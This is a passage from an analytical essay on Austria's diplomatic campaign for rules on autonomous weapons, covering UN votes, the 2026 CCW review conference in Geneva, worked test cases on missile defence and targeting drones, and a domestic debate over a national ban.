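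The other doubt about a treaty is whether the major military powers would join. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the conference that their lack of political will was one of the main barriers to progress. Klare reports that Russia and the United States had opposed binding rules in the CCW. The United States, Britain, Japan and several other governments said in Vienna that the CCW remained the right forum. A treaty made elsewhere, without the main producers, might restrain only countries without such weapons, or leave its members facing adversaries who kept theirs.

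Spoljaric answered that humanitarian treaties save lives even if not every country ratifies them, because they influence government policy and the choices of arms manufacturers. Aguirre added that a treaty would not stop its members from developing defences against autonomous weapons. Landmine production fell sharply after the 1997 ban, including in some countries that never joined, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left that treaty because they fear Russia. The nuclear ban has not disarmed any great power, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably do more to shape exports and the purchases of smaller armies than to disarm one. Even those effects would depend on some of the big exporters taking part.

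### Before the weapons spread

The fourth premise is the reason for the reference to Oppenheimer. Austria fears that the most advanced states will start using autonomous weapons in battle while diplomats are still negotiating, and that armed groups will then acquire the technology. It also worries that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than anyone can calm the situation. The comparison with the atomic bomb works for the timing but not for the weapon itself because, as Kmentt told his audience in 2026, autonomous weapons are not weapons of mass destruction and will be relatively cheap.

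It is too late to set limits before any autonomous weapons are in use. Human Rights Watch notes that some have existed for years, within narrow limits on where and how long they operate. The organisers of the Vienna lecture named air defence systems and loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking, as examples already on the battlefield. Bilgeri acknowledges this, and Kmentt calls the weapons a reality. Their claim can only be that states still have time to set limits before unrestricted use becomes normal.

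The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a precedent, since states agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely. But armies could do without blinding lasers, whereas autonomous weapons give them speed because they don't have to wait for a data link or an operator's reaction. According to *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a report by the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), every technologically advanced country is pursuing autonomy for this reason.

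### Test case: incoming missiles

If a warship's radar detected ten missiles 30 kilometres away, each flying at 1,000 metres per second, the crew would have 30 seconds to identify them and respond, or three seconds per missile. If a person had to approve every shot, some missiles would probably get through. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that speakers at a UN internet forum raised this military need to respond to fast, large-scale attacks.

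A ship's defence system that fires by itself is an autonomous weapon under Austria's definition, but Austria would allow it, with regulation, because it can meet Austria's conditions. The captain knows how the system works and switches it on only when she expects an attack. She can restrict it to fast objects heading for the ship, for a few minutes, in airspace without civilian traffic. She decides in advance which kinds of object it may destroy, and she can foresee the result reasonably well.

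The limits matter more than a last-second human check. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired, and both airmen died. The crew were involved in the decision, but they had very little time and the computer wrongly indicated an attack. Austria calls the tendency to trust such a computer "automation bias" and wants rules that states cannot evade through "nominal human input". Its proposal does not explain whether a system that attacks crewed aircraft, such as the Tornado, is selecting objects or persons.

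### Test case: human targets

Suppose an army sends a drone into a town to find and kill enemy fighters without further instructions. The town has 5,000 civilians and 50 fighters, and the software misclassifies 1 percent of the people it sees. It will correctly identify about 50 fighters and mistake about 50 civilians for fighters. About half of the people it selects will be civilians, although its makers could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy.

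Austria could reject this drone without mentioning dignity. The operator can't foresee whom it will kill, and fighters and civilians are mixed together, so tighter limits on time and area would not help the drone tell them apart. An attack with these results would very likely also violate existing law.

If engineers reduce the error rate to 0.01 percent, the drone will select an average of one civilian in every two such operations. A platoon of frightened soldiers might well do worse. Spoljaric's rule would still prohibit the drone because it targets people. Under Austria's wording, the drone's legality would depend on whether selecting a fighter by algorithm always violates his dignity, even when the algorithm identifies him correctly.

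The army could also have an officer confirm each target on a screen. If she genuinely decides, the drone no longer counts as an autonomous weapon, because a person intervenes before every attack. But an officer who has two seconds per face and almost never refuses is in the same position as the benefits official who signs whatever the software recommends. Austria's warning about nominal input covers this arrangement, though its 2024 submission sets no minimum time for the decision and no test of whether the officer has really made it.

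## What Austria's campaign on autonomous weapons has achieved

Austria has made autonomous weapons a regular subject at the UN General Assembly, and large majorities have backed its resolutions. It has had less visible influence on the text that diplomats drafted in Geneva, and no legally binding instrument exists. The best chance so far came at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, where a clear majority of governments wanted to negotiate a protocol, but Russia and the United States blocked it.

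### Taking the subject to New York

Others raised the problem of autonomous weapons before Austria did. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, the UN expert Christof Heyns took the subject to the Human Rights Council in 2013, and talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began in 2014. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument, but they never obtained consensus.

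Austria's distinctive contribution was to open a second forum for the issue, the UN General Assembly, alongside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2022 it gathered 70 states behind a joint statement in New York, as Kmentt recounts, and in 2023 it led the group that tabled the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. In resolution 78/241, adopted that December, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. About a third of UN members don't belong to the CCW, and the Assembly gave them a vote on a matter they could otherwise only observe.

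Austria had plenty of help. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference at which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a treaty. That October, four weeks before the First Committee voted, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Another government would probably have tabled a similar resolution before long, but Austria was the one that did, and this is the achievement it can claim with most confidence. Its 2024 Vienna conference kept attention on the subject, although the organisers acknowledged, according to Klare, that it had reached no conclusion on exactly how to regulate the weapons.

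### What the votes measure

In the First Committee, 164 states voted for Austria's text in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the figure for October 2026 at 163. Support was very broad from the beginning and has not grown since.

The opposition has stayed small, but it now includes more powerful states. Russia voted against the first three resolutions, and India voted against the first. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, but it and Israel voted against the 2025 one. Poland and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024, so Austria did not have the support of the whole EU.

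Voting for these resolutions also commits a government to very little. The main result of the 2024 text, resolution 79/62, was two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. In the 2025 text, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Voting yes did not oblige a government to accept a treaty, so the United States could support two of the resolutions while opposing binding rules.

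The number of governments that want a treaty is therefore well below 163. Halfway through the Geneva conference, campaigners counted 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is a large bloc in a convention with 128 parties. The votes in New York helped Austria show how few governments were opposed, but the CCW's consensus rule allows even a few to block a treaty.

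### Who shaped the text

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported using it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

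The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a UN transcript, the chair of a later meeting credits In den Bosch's leadership. The agreed definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, according to WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the definition as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

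Austria uses a very similar definition, but so does the ICRC, which also recommended the prohibit-and-regulate approach in 2021, three years before the Vienna conference. The March 2026 draft contained the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Austria prefers "meaningful human control", whereas the Pentagon's own policy on these weapons uses "appropriate" human "judgment". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) argues that the two countries had weakened the text considerably by September. Austrian diplomats may well have influenced particular passages, but no sentence can be clearly traced to them from the public record.

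The definition also leaves out much of what armies now do with AI. WOZ reports that the United States used AI to help select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. If an officer approved each target, the weapons used were not autonomous under the agreed definition.

### Five days in Geneva

In den Bosch had said in March that governments would realistically miss Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty. Supporters could hope at most for a mandate in November to negotiate one. The ICRC urged states to launch negotiations on a new protocol in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and Stop Killer Robots (2026) made the same demand. In a video message to the conference, Guterres asked for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits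 a Dead End* (2026).

The conference opened on Monday, 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda to stop observers such as the EU from speaking. From Tuesday, delegates discussed autonomous weapons informally, behind closed doors. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year.

By Thursday evening the proposal's main passages were all in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording that they have not agreed. Løvold describes how the majority then gave ground:

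1. On Friday afternoon the text on the screen proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", which would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
2. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
3. At about two in the morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
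4. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States also opposed a specific mandate for a binding ban, but the objections Løvold reports from the last hours came from Russia. On the first day, Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) had named India and Israel as further opponents of binding rules.

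States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### A step forward or a dead end?

Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Switzerland chaired the conference and had an interest in its success, but the claim has some support. In the previous mandate, from 2023, the CCW told its experts to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. The new mandate requires them to produce the instrument itself within two years.

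The word "elaborate" is also less harmful than the dispute over it suggests, because UN diplomats can still produce a treaty under that wording if they want one. Russia used it in a 2019 UN resolution that set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention in 2024.

But the cybercrime committee had a mandate to write a convention, and it could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The CCW's experts have no such mandate and cannot fall back on a vote. Their two years of work could end in a political declaration, and either Russia or the United States can insist on that outcome in 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement".

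The pessimists have the better case. Austria wanted binding force and specific prohibitions, and its opponents removed both. Governments have gained a deadline and a somewhat clearer task, which could matter if policy changes in Washington and Moscow, but nothing in the mandate makes such a change more likely. Militaries want autonomous weapons for their speed and efficiency and to reduce casualties among their own soldiers, as Kmentt (2025) acknowledged in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and those reasons will still apply in 2028.

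### Austria's part, and its seat on the Security Council

Foreign minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger had warned of autonomous weapons in her September speech to the General Assembly and called for clear international rules. Heute covered the speech in *Meinl-Reisinger warnt bei UN vor "Terminator"-Szenario* (2026). After Geneva, she called the outcome disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the problem. According to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026), she said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating position and would keep working for regulation.

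It is much less clear what Austria's diplomats did in the closed meetings. Løvold's account of the final days does not mention them, and the mediator in WOZ's report is Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser. On the first evening, he showed a Peruvian colleague a draft under which states would prepare negotiations and decide later whether the agreement would be legally or politically binding. He then approached the American and Russian representatives. The final text postpones the same decision, so it is closer to Wollenmann's compromise than to anything Austria had asked for.

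In January 2027 Austria begins a two-year term on the Security Council, which will coincide almost exactly with the new CCW mandate. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but Russia and the United States can veto its resolutions, so Austria has no more chance of getting binding rules there than in Geneva. Austria can hold debates, particularly in a month when it presides, and raise the use of autonomous weapons in specific wars, but this would again be influence over the agenda, which it already has.

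### The dispute over a national ban

On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the foreign affairs committee of the National Council, the lower house of Austria's parliament, unanimously adopted a motion on autonomous weapons (APA-OTS, *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus*, 2026). The three governing parties, the conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ and the liberal NEOS, had tabled it. The motion asks the foreign minister to keep working for an internationally binding ban on autonomous weapons without human control over critical functions, above all the choice of targets and the use of force. It also calls for international rules on all other autonomous weapons and for a common EU position.

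The committee's vote changes little in practice. It is a recommendation to the full National Council, and even a resolution of the full house would not legally bind Foreign Minister Meinl-Reisinger, who told the committee that she already treated the issue as a core subject of foreign policy. But the vote was unanimous, which protects the policy against a change of government, since the right-wing FPÖ, the largest party in parliament, also supported it. FPÖ deputy Reifberger wanted Austria to concentrate on a few subjects in the Security Council, including this one.

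The parties disagreed about what Austria should do at home. The Greens proposed a national law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and select and attack human targets by themselves. Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP said the parties agreed on all the core demands, but there were concerns about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens replied that Austria needed such a law to represent its position credibly abroad. He added that, as far as he could tell, resistance came from a single section of the defence ministry.

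The FPÖ was willing to support the Greens' motion too, but the two parties together have far fewer seats than the coalition. The motion is not among the adopted resolutions that APA-OTS lists at the top of its report, so it very probably failed.

Austria's history supports the Greens' position. Austria banned anti-personnel mines by national law in January 1997, months before governments agreed on the international treaty, and banned cluster munitions in December 2007, also before the treaty on those weapons. Belgium had banned both even earlier, and many other countries later accepted the same bans by treaty. The ÖVP could answer that everyone knows what a landmine is, whereas governments only agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in September 2026, and a hasty law might forbid air defences that Austria wants to buy. The Greens' wording largely avoids this problem because it concerns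 human targets. A ban in those terms would restrict the Austrian army little, and opponents could no longer easily reply that Austria is asking them to give up weapons it has not renounced itself.

### Inside or outside the CCW

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks in two ways. They could ask the UN General Assembly to open negotiations, which it can do by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. The 98 states that campaigners counted are about half of the UN's members, which would probably be enough if all of them voted in favour. Alternatively, a group of willing states could start negotiations on its own, as happened with cluster munitions in the Oslo Process. Norway convened the first meeting of that process three months after a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations about those weapons in November 2006, and governments adopted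 a treaty in May 2008.

The CCW's recent record is a strong argument for leaving. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and its review conference a year later did not formally adopt an agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Global Issues that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere. He expects their decision to depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028.

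Wollenmann makes the best argument for staying in the CCW talks. He describes them as one of the last processes on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together with many other states, and he considers that valuable in itself. The United States has left the World Health Organization and the Human Rights Council but still attends the CCW. None of the three has joined the treaties on landmines or cluster munitions, and they would almost certainly stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons.

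The 42 countries for which Brazil spoke in 2025 supported a treaty but wanted to negotiate it within the CCW. In its remarks to the New York consultations that May, Austria called them a "bridge" to the work in Geneva and suggested that states outside the CCW might join it or attend as observers. To move negotiations out of the CCW, Austria would have to persuade some of its own partners that the Geneva talks had failed, after presenting the New York consultations as support for them.

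Austria would also need a partner from outside Europe to lead with it. Rauf says many delegations increasingly see the EU as hypocritical because it intervenes strongly over Ukraine and stays relatively quiet about Gaza. Austria may be more trusted on disarmament than the EU as a whole, but a process led jointly with Brazil or Costa Rica would be less open to the charge of hypocrisy.

The three powers' presence in Geneva justifies the delay only if they might eventually accept limits. In November the United States opposed a mandate for a binding ban, and Russia reportedly refused even the word "negotiate". If supporters gave the CCW until the end of 2028 and then needed as long as the Oslo Process took, they would have a treaty in early 2030. If they began drafting outside the CCW in early 2027 while still attending its sessions, they could have one by the middle of 2028, before the Geneva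 mandate runs out. Russia and the United States could then use the outside process as an excuse to stop cooperating in the CCW, but their positions in November suggest they are cooperating little already.
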